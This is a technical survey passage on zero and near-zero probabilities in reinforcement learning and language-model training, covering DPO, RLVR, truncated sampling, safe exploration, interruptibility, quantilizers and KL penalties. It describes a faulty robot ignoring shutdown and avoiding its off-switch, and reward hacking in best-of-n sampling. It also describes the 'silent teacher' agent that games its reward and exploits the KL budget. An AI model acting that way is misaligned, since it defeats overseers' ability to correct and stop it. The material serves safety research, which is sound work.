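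Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that a shutdown switch shouldn't depend on the model being right, since its purpose is to work when other safeguards have failed. In Carey's main example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is truly worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ, and ignores an order to shut down. In 5 per cent of games, the robot has this error and θ is 1, so it loses 50. The game's expected value is therefore negative whatever the human does, because no other outcome is worth more than 2.

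The theorems about waiting and obedience don't cover this robot, because they assume that its beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey argues that making the robot uncertain about everything that might matter may not fix this, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and the approximations that real systems would need may contain errors of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, though they warn that an overconfident robot is hard to correct.

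Another reply is that the robot can notice when its model fits badly. Milli and colleagues propose that it follow every order for a trial period and check whether its model predicts them. If it doesn't, the robot defers to the human from then on. This would help the robot that considers only U = 1 and U = 2, because ten presses in a row have a probability of at most two in a million under either hypothesis. Carey describes a robot that would pass the test and still fail, because it treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action every time.

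Carey prefers a small, carefully verified module that shuts the robot down on command, whatever the rest of the system believes. In the example, this lets the human order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which raises the expected value to 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid states where the switch works if it can. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown can also fail, because a large enough reward makes it seek shutdown even when it is working properly. Carey also tried making the robot indifferent to shutdown, and found that even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch made the robot avoid it.

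## What happens when a language model is trained with probabilities at or near zero?

A language model learns little from reinforcement learning about answers it almost never gives, because the training uses only answers the model produces. Training on people's preferences can push an answer's probability towards zero based on one person's judgment. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but the settings developers use for sampling often do.

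### From preferences to probabilities

Developers often ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning such choices into rewards, assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and a temperature of 1. If 75 per cent of people prefer A, the reward gap is log 3, or about 1.1.

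Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to these choices. It then trains the language model to maximise its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref. The best policy for a given prompt is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this formula to avoid training a separate reward model:

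1. r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z
2. r(A) − r(B) = β log( π*(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β log( π*(B) / π_ref(B) )

Line 1 rearranges the formula for the best policy, and Z cancels in line 2. Putting line 2 into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss that direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises for each pair in which A beat B:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β log( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) )

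Line 1 requires π_ref(y) > 0 for every answer y, which Rafailov and colleagues assume in their main theorem. If the reference policy assigns zero probability to an answer, so does the best policy, and line 1 then contains log(0/0).

A reference model that uses a softmax meets the condition, but it can assign tiny probabilities to answers that came from a different model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose answers come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4.

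### Unanimous preferences

Combining the formulas gives the odds of A against B under the best policy:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] × [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β)

If the reference gives A and B the same probability, the odds are as follows.

| Share of people who prefer A | Odds with β = 1 | Odds with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 59,049 |
| 99% | 99 | about 10²⁰ |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

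If every rater prefers response A to response B, the implied reward gap is infinite, so the best policy gives B probability zero at any finite KL penalty weight β. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made this argument in 2023, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) develops it further.

Preference datasets often appear unanimous even though people rarely are, because many contain only one judgement per pair. If 75 per cent of people prefer A to B and only one person judges the pair, the data show a 100 per cent preference for whichever option that person chose. Even three randomly chosen people would all agree about 44 per cent of the time.

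Raising β doesn't solve this, because the loss keeps falling as B becomes less likely relative to A, whatever the value of β. Changing β affects how quickly B's probability falls but not where it ends up.

The loss also depends only on the ratio between A and B, so A can lose probability as well. Suppose the reference gives probability 1/3 to each of A, B and a third answer, C, that nobody has judged. With β = 0.1, the losses are:

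| Policy | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (not judged) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Mostly A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Mostly C | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although it almost always gives an answer that nobody has judged. Fisch and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever no answer appears in more than one pair and the model can set each answer's probability freely. A real model can't set them entirely freely, because they all depend on the same parameters, and developers stop training long before any probability reaches zero. But Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they seem, since models have billions of parameters and most pairs have very few labels. Several other groups have seen preferred answers lose probability during DPO training.

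### Finite targets and pessimism

Azar and colleagues' own fix, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that has a finite target. For a unanimous pair, the target is to multiply the odds of A against B by e^(1/(2β)), about 148 when β is 0.1. The squared error penalises a policy that exceeds this target, so B keeps a positive probability.

Fisch and colleagues reintroduce the reward model. They fit one to the preferences, then train the policy until the reward gaps implied by its probabilities match the reward model's. These targets are finite if the reward model's gaps are finite. An unrestricted reward model fitted to unanimous labels would also have infinite gaps, but developers have standard ways to restrict one. Another version of the method uses several reward models and maximises the worst-case improvement across them. In experiments, these methods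 did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data, and better on biased data.

Barla and colleagues use pessimism without a separate reward model. They split the preference data into parts and train a policy on each. After rescaling, they give each answer the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, so an answer needs support from every part of the data.

The method's guarantee requires the data to cover only a single policy, whereas DPO's guarantees require the data to cover every candidate policy. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had similar guarantees but assumed some knowledge of the distribution that produced the answers, which developers lack when the answers come from someone else's model. The proof applies only to finite sets of prompts and answers, and sets a limit on the reward gaps in advance. In tests, the method improved on DPO for models with seven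 or eight billion parameters. Exact sampling from the combined policy is slow for prompts on which the separate policies disagree.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough. Their condition for each pair is

log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) > −( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

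This holds exactly when RLHF's best policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Suppose the reference model makes B 1,000 times as likely as A, but 75 per cent of people prefer A. With β = 1, training multiplies A's odds by 3, so B is still about 333 times as likely as A. With β = 0.1, training multiplies A's odds by 59,049, so A becomes about 59 times as likely as B.

Yang and colleagues' formulas give DPO and RLHF the same best policy whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, although they conclude that the two methods have different objectives when the condition fails. With β = 1 in the example, DPO's loss is also lowest when B is 333 times as likely as A. The condition therefore determines whether this shared policy matches people's preferences, not whether the two methods have the same best policy.

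Their point about training is more persuasive. DPO's gradient weakens as the policy improves on the reference, so training may stall while B is still more likely than A. In the example with β = 1, the gradient's scaling factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.001 by the time A and B were equally likely. Yang and colleagues add a constraint that pushes the policy to make A more likely than B, and report better benchmark results than with earlier methods. By design, the constraint overrides RLHF's balance between reward and closeness to the reference.

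When the data contain unanimous labels, DPO has an infinite target for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, while RLHF can stop at whatever finite gap its reward model gives.

Both methods can also fail because no reward function fits the preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens. If 75 per cent of people prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 90 per cent prefer A to C. If the true figure is 80 per cent, no rewards fit all three comparisons, however large the model, even though people rank the answers consistently. The test for a fit adds the log-odds for the first two comparisons and subtracts the log-odds for the third, so it also needs every preference to be strictly between 0 and 1. If all three preferences were unanimous, the sum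 would be ∞ + ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

### Why rare answers are hard to reinforce

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgements with an automatic check for tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model writes an answer, a program marks it right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers with rewards r₁ and r₂. Let z be the difference between their scores and p the softmax probability of the first answer. The expected reward is J = p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂.

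1. p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
2. dp/dz = p(1 − p)
3. dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

The gradient is the reward gap times p(1 − p), so it approaches zero as p does, however much better the first answer is. The table uses a reward gap of 1 and a step size of 1. The last column gives the chance that the first answer appears at least once in 16 samples.

| p | Gradient | Steps to reach p = 0.5 | Chance of appearing in 16 samples |
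|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 14 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 110 | 15% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | about 10,000 | 0.16% |

These step counts assume that the developer knows the exact gradient, but in practice the developer estimates it from samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, describes a common method called group relative policy optimisation. The method samples a group of answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If all the answers in a group of 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. At p = 0.0001, only about one group in 625 contains a right answer.

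### Questions gained and lost

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of training lets models solve new questions or only makes them more reliable on questions they could already solve. They gave each model and its earlier version the same questions, allowed thousands of attempts on most of them, and counted a question as solved if at least one attempt was right.

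The first six models in the table made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at each question in other subjects. OLMo-2 made 256 attempts at each mathematics question, and OVR-7B, which also handles images, made 8,192. "Gained" means that only the trained version solved the question, and "lost" means that only the earlier version did.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
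|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The differences for the last three could easily be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one run of the test and not in the next. The differences for the ProRL models are much too large to be due to chance.

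The trained models were still much better on a single attempt. ProRL averaged 65.4 per cent accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks, up from 54.5 per cent for its earlier version. In a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28 per cent of questions on the first attempt and the earlier version solved 4 per cent. But with 1,024 attempts, ProRL reached 30 per cent and the earlier version reached 40 per cent.

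Further training does not always cause these losses. Wu and colleagues also trained one 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same dataset. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, maintained or increased the number of questions solved in 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced that number on four. Supervised training can raise the probability of a solution that the model would never have sampled, because the solution comes from the dataset.

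### Evidence that training extends what models can solve

By contrast, the 2025 ProRL paper argued that long enough training does expand what a model can solve, especially where the original model was weak. Some of Wu and colleagues' results support this. On one graph-colouring task, the earlier version solved none of the questions on a single attempt, while ProRL solved 88 per cent. On the planning task boxnet, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, by 49 per cent to 35 per cent.

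Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected in 2025 that counting final answers gives the original model credit for lucky guesses. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 99.97 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 8,192 attempts. When Wen and colleagues also checked the reasoning, reinforcement learning looked better. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that occasional false passes can affect their counts when there are many attempts.

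A model may also solve new problems by combining skills it already has. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a model that chooses one of several known skills at each step and learns only whether its final answer is right. They define the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step as

P(final answer is right | skill chosen) / P(final answer is right | skill not chosen)

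Training makes the skill more likely at that step if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the correct skills have a clear enough advantage, the model learns the whole sequence in a number of training rounds that grows only with the square of the sequence's length. If partly correct sequences bring no advantage, learning can take exponentially long.

A weak starting model can also learn the wrong method. Suppose a proper first step leads to a right answer 20 per cent of the time, because the model usually makes a mistake later, while a crude shortcut works 30 per cent of the time. The ratio for the proper step is at most 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, so training makes the model less likely to take that step, even though the step would always lead to a right answer if the model mastered the later ones.

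Barzilai and colleagues assume that the trainer keeps sampling until an answer passes the check. This takes 10,000 attempts on average if the chance of success is 0.0001, and never ends if the chance is zero. Their result is compatible with the counts of gained and lost questions, since a model can learn new combinations on some questions while losing rare solutions to others. Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, so the balance of gains and losses may be different for the much larger models that leading companies train.

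### Exact zeros and answers that nobody has seen

A model that has failed a question 8,192 times may still have a nonzero probability of answering it correctly. Wu and colleagues calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that this probability is below about 1 in 2,700. The difference between zero and a tiny positive probability can matter a great deal in training.

Suppose the right answer has probability 0.0001 and earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. The formula for the best policy multiplies the right answer's probability by e^10, or about 22,000, and then rescales, which raises it to 0.69. A probability of exactly zero would stay at zero. When the probability is tiny but positive, the objective strongly favours the right answer, so the obstacle is finding it.

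Wu and colleagues also prove that this ideal update multiplies the probability of every right answer to a question by the same factor, which is never below 1, so it can't reduce the chance of solving a question in a given number of attempts. The lost questions must result from differences between real training and the ideal, such as limited samples or changes to parameters that affect many questions at once. Their experiments don't show which of these is responsible.

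### Truncated sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) describes the two usual rules. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

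For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. With a threshold of 0.95, top-p sampling keeps the first three, rescales their probabilities to 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625, and sets the fourth to exactly zero. Wu and colleagues used this threshold in their tests, so top-p sampling may have ruled out some answers that their models never gave, even though the softmax gave those answers positive probability.

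Truncation also distorts the importance weights used in training. Developers usually sample a large batch of answers and then update the model on it several times, so the later updates use answers sampled from an older version of the model. They correct for this by weighting each token as in off-policy evaluation, with the current model as the target policy.

If the model hasn't changed, every weight should be 1. But if the developer truncates during sampling and not during training, the first token's weight is 0.60/0.625 = 0.96, and the second and third tokens have the same weight. The average weight is below 1 by 0.04, the probability of the missing token, as Sachdeva and colleagues' result about support divergence predicts. The weight for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' weights, so this small error compounds, and after 100 such tokens the weight would be about 0.017.

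### Keeping the sampling mask

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a remedy called "Keep Sampling Mask". During sampling, the system records which tokens the truncation rule kept at each position. It then applies the same mask to the current model during training, so both sets of probabilities cover the same tokens.

In the example, the unchanged model's weights become 0.625/0.625 = 1, as they should. If an update changes the four probabilities to 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, the mask rescales the first to 0.50/0.90 = 0.556, which gives a weight of 0.556/0.625 = 0.89.

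The mask restores the support condition by shrinking the set of actions, as Sachdeva and colleagues did when they forbade unsupported actions. It has a similar drawback, because the model can't learn from the batch that a token outside the mask would have started a better answer. A developer could instead sample without truncation during training and truncate only when people use the model. But in the example, about one token in 25 sampled during training would then come from the unlikely tail, and a long answer would contain many such tokens.

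*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already used masks of this kind in training. It used top-p masks to keep a model from choosing irrelevant words, and took each mask from a copy of the model that it updated only periodically.

Probabilities near zero can also produce very large gradients in the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a token probability 0.1, the version of the model that generated the batch gave it 0.0001, and the current model gives it 0.000001. The usual estimate of the divergence contains the ratio 0.1/0.000001, so one occurrence of the token produces a gradient of about 100,000 with respect to its log-probability. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of notes on the report, identifies this ratio as a source of unbounded gradients. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the token's importance weight, which is 0.01 here, and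 this reduces the size of the gradient to about 0.1.

DeepSeek also uses a mask that drops a whole answer from training if it scored below its group's average and the current model has moved too far from the version that wrote it. DeepSeek measures this distance as the average logarithm of the tokens' probability ratios. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARM* that opposite changes cancel in this average. If one token has become ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, their logarithms average to zero, as if neither had changed.

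The mask uses the absolute values of the logarithms of the probability ratios, so that increases and decreases don't cancel. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 70.4 per cent accuracy with this mask and 67.3 per cent with a two-sided version that lets changes cancel. The method assumes that every probability ratio is finite and greater than zero. If an update gave a sampled token a probability of exactly zero, the logarithm of its ratio would be infinite.

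## Does adding randomness solve the problem, and what does it cost?

Randomness can give every action positive probability, but an agent that eventually tries every action will also try any that cause permanent harm. Full support in a reference policy creates a different risk, because an agent trained to stay close to that policy can learn to frequently take a bad action that the policy rarely takes.

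### Exploring when one action is fatal

Suppose the van's program chooses among ten moves at each step, and one of them wrecks the van. With epsilon-exploration and ε = 0.01, the program chooses that move with probability 0.001 per step. The van's chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is about one in 22,000.

The program can also explore less as time passes. The table gives the van's chance of survival for three schedules.

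| Probability of the fatal move at step t | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.001/t | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.001/t² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The van can survive forever only if the probabilities add up to a finite number, as in the last row. But then the program explores each move only a finite number of times, and the usual proofs that a learning algorithm finds the best policy rely on the algorithm trying every action infinitely often.

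The conflict arises under any schedule. If a move is fatal, the chance that the program has wrecked the van by a given time equals the chance that it has tried the move at least once by then. The van in the second row usually survives a million steps because the program has almost certainly never tried the move.

### Agents that try everything

More sophisticated exploration doesn't remove the danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected reward in every computable environment approaches the best achievable from their current position. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, since it only has to do as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

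The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. For a single action, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent takes the action only finitely many times, although it has infinitely many chances.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent takes the action once more, and then gives the maximum reward for ever.
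3. The agent never takes the action again, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way.
4. In the second environment it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.

An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every action and, by the same argument, longer plans too. If a plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most 0.99^k, which goes to zero as k grows. The agent survives only if it stops getting opportunities to carry out such plans.

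Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent in that position "incapacitated" because, they argue, an advanced agent that can't even destroy itself has lost a great deal of ability. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, and it doesn't suit a van behind a crash barrier either. The theorem also gives no time limit, and the second row of the table shows how long "eventually" can be.

The imagined environment is the reverse of the one in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where the first deviation brings zero reward forever. An agent that takes that possibility seriously may never start exploring, but an agent has to keep exploring if it can't rule out a lasting high reward that it hasn't found yet.

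AIXI weighs such possibilities by their probability and may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of 1/2 that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a plan that tries the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the change will never come. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying the second action, even if the change comes at step 101.

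### Keeping a way back

Much research on exploration assumes ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so an agent can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, for example, because it can't fly back to where it started after a crash. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

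Moldovan and Abbeel require only that the agent can probably get home. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a return policy will bring it back with probability at least δ. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They use a stricter condition that is easier to check but may rule out some safe policies. In their tests, including one on Martian terrain, this method explored better than classical methods.

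A list of safe actions can't replace the condition, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on how many times it is taken. Suppose a mountain road has a 1 per cent chance of trapping the van on each trip. If δ is 0.9, ten trips are acceptable but eleven are not.

Averaging over uncertainty can also mislead. Suppose the road home is either always open or always blocked, with equal probability. A model that uses the average gives each attempt an independent 50 per cent chance, so at least one of ten attempts seems almost certain to succeed. The true chance is still 50 per cent, because if the road is blocked, every attempt fails.

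*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a few states that the designers know to be safe. The agent uses a statistical model to infer which other states are safe, and visits only those that it is confident are safe and can return from. This assumes that the starting set is safe and that safety varies smoothly enough to predict. The agent will never reach a good region if the only way there is through states it can't confirm as safe.

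### Asking a mentor

An agent can leave exploration to someone who knows the dangers. Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes hands control to a mentor. It is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. Since it has only a finite amount to learn, the probability that it hands over control goes to zero, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

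The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding an inescapable trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

The mentor doesn't have to be skilled but must avoid the traps. The mentee's hypotheses must also include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Even then, only the mentee's exploration is safe, because the mentee may still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

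Kosoy's version is stricter, since the agent takes an action in a given state only after seeing the mentor take it there. The agent is guaranteed to perform well only if the mentor always has some chance of taking the best action, so the positivity assumption now applies to the mentor instead of the agent. This method needs a finite number of fully observable states, because otherwise the agent might never see the same state twice.

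A mentor could instead veto dangerous actions as they come up, which interferes less with the agent. But people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one.

### Learning in simulation

A simulator lets a driving program crash without hurting anyone, so the program can try every action any number of times. But the simulator's designers must already know what those actions would do in the real world, either from physics or from records of someone taking them.

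Training can also produce policies that exploit the simulator's errors. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites such policies that earned high rewards in simulation but would have earned little in reality. A hazard missing from the simulator is especially dangerous because the program never learns to avoid it.

### Interruptions that leave room to explore

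A person can prevent some accidents by interrupting an agent, but the interruptions affect what the agent learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to work outside.

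An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though no one will ever interrupt it again. To learn this, it has to keep exploring in the situations where people press the interrupt button. If every press took control away from the agent, it would never try its own actions there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the agent obey each press with a probability that stays below 1 but rises towards 1.

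In one of their schedules, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and ignores the button with the same probability. The chance of both is 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often even if someone presses the button on every visit. But it would ignore about 199 of the first 10,000 presses. Multiplying both probabilities by a constant below 1 would reduce this number and slow down learning.

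An unlimited sum also makes a fatal move certain in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong's proof for this schedule assumes that every state is reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover irreversible damage, and preventing such damage is one of the main reasons to have a stop button.

The effect of interruptions also depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning values each action as if the best available action will follow it, so a forced stop doesn't make the previous action look worse. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it, unless designers replace the forced action in its calculations with one drawn from its own policy.

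### Quantilizers

Giving some actions zero probability can be a safeguard when an agent has a powerful incentive to misbehave. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from a 2016 paper, starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of the work, the expected cost of using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of using the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

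For the proof, let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, P(a) the quantilizer's probability of a, and c(a) any nonnegative cost.

1. P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q
2. Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

Suppose one action causes £10 million of damage, no other action does any harm, and people take the harmful one with probability one in a million. The expected damage is £10 when people act and at most £1,000 when a 0.01-quantilizer does. An agent that maximised a faulty utility function might choose the harmful action every time. The designers only need to know that people rarely take the harmful action, not which action it is.

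A quantilizer never takes an action that has probability zero under the base distribution. If the base has full support, the protection depends on q. With q equal to one in a million, a quantilizer could take the £10 million action every time. The protection also weakens over repeated decisions. Ten separate choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

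Developers of language models use a similar method called best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. This makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so a larger n allows more improvement and more harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that for a broad class of such methods, the true quality of the answers inevitably rises at first and then falls as selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the problem to reward models that are accurate only on typical answers. Its method subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical answers, a form of pessimism like that used in off-policy evaluation.

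### Staying close to an imitator

A KL penalty also keeps an action's probability at zero if the reference policy gives it zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under the penalty is a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. Cromwell's rule, which warns against priors of zero, is therefore bad advice when an action would be disastrous.

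The reference policy is usually a model that imitates people, and such a model can give some probability to actions they would never take. Suppose a driver never uses the tunnel, but the imitator gives it probability 0.01. A new policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it, and the driver's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01, but the new policy's divergence from the driver is infinite.

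No way of learning from examples avoids this completely. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that, however many examples an imitator has seen, there are cases where it might give an answer to a new question that some possible demonstrator would never give.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show how an agent can exploit this uncertainty. Their imitator predicts a person's actions with Solomonoff's mixture, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses.

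1. Take any hypothesis about the person. Build a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then acts to get nearly the maximum reward.
2. Suppose the twin takes 20 more bits to describe. Its prior is then about a millionth of the original's.
3. The two make the same predictions until the event, so no earlier data can change this ratio.
4. When the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about one in a million. An agent can therefore switch to it for good at a total cost of about 14 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give).

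More data on the person barely helps. Some simple events will already have occurred in that data, but the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

### The silent teacher

To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student and served as the reference policy. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

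The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more rewards. It spent most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. The 10-nat agent stayed silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

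A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an outcome certain if the reference policy gives it a probability of one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you," which is a plausible guess. The experiment supports the idea that once a model has used some of its budget to start a strange habit, continuing it adds little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silences were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. However, the experiment doesn't test the claim that high-reward policies are usually simple, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian.

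In the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter suggested that the KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and hardly restricts long-term plans. A reader of the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* replied that strange behaviour with a low divergence might still look strange in a high-level summary. A summary such as "the teacher ignores the student" might be easier to penalise than each silence, but the reader said this would need testing.

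*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tries another safeguard, which gives a bonus only to answers whose likelihood under the reference model falls within a chosen range. The table compares two incomplete versions with the original model.

| Version | Instructions followed (score) | Quality of answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
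| No lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| No upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |

Only the variant with both limits improved both scores. The model could earn the bonus for answers to which the reference model assigned very low probability if there was no lower limit, and for unusually predictable text if there was no upper limit. The silent teacher example suggests why predictability alone is a poor sign of good behaviour, since silence becomes predictable after a while.

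### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues would replace the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns. Barla and colleagues take the same minimum across their separately trained policies. Suppose a driver can take a tunnel or a bridge, and three hypotheses give the tunnel a probability of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and so the bridge 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The lowest probabilities are 0 for the tunnel and 0.8 for the bridge. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the imitator asks the driver what to do.

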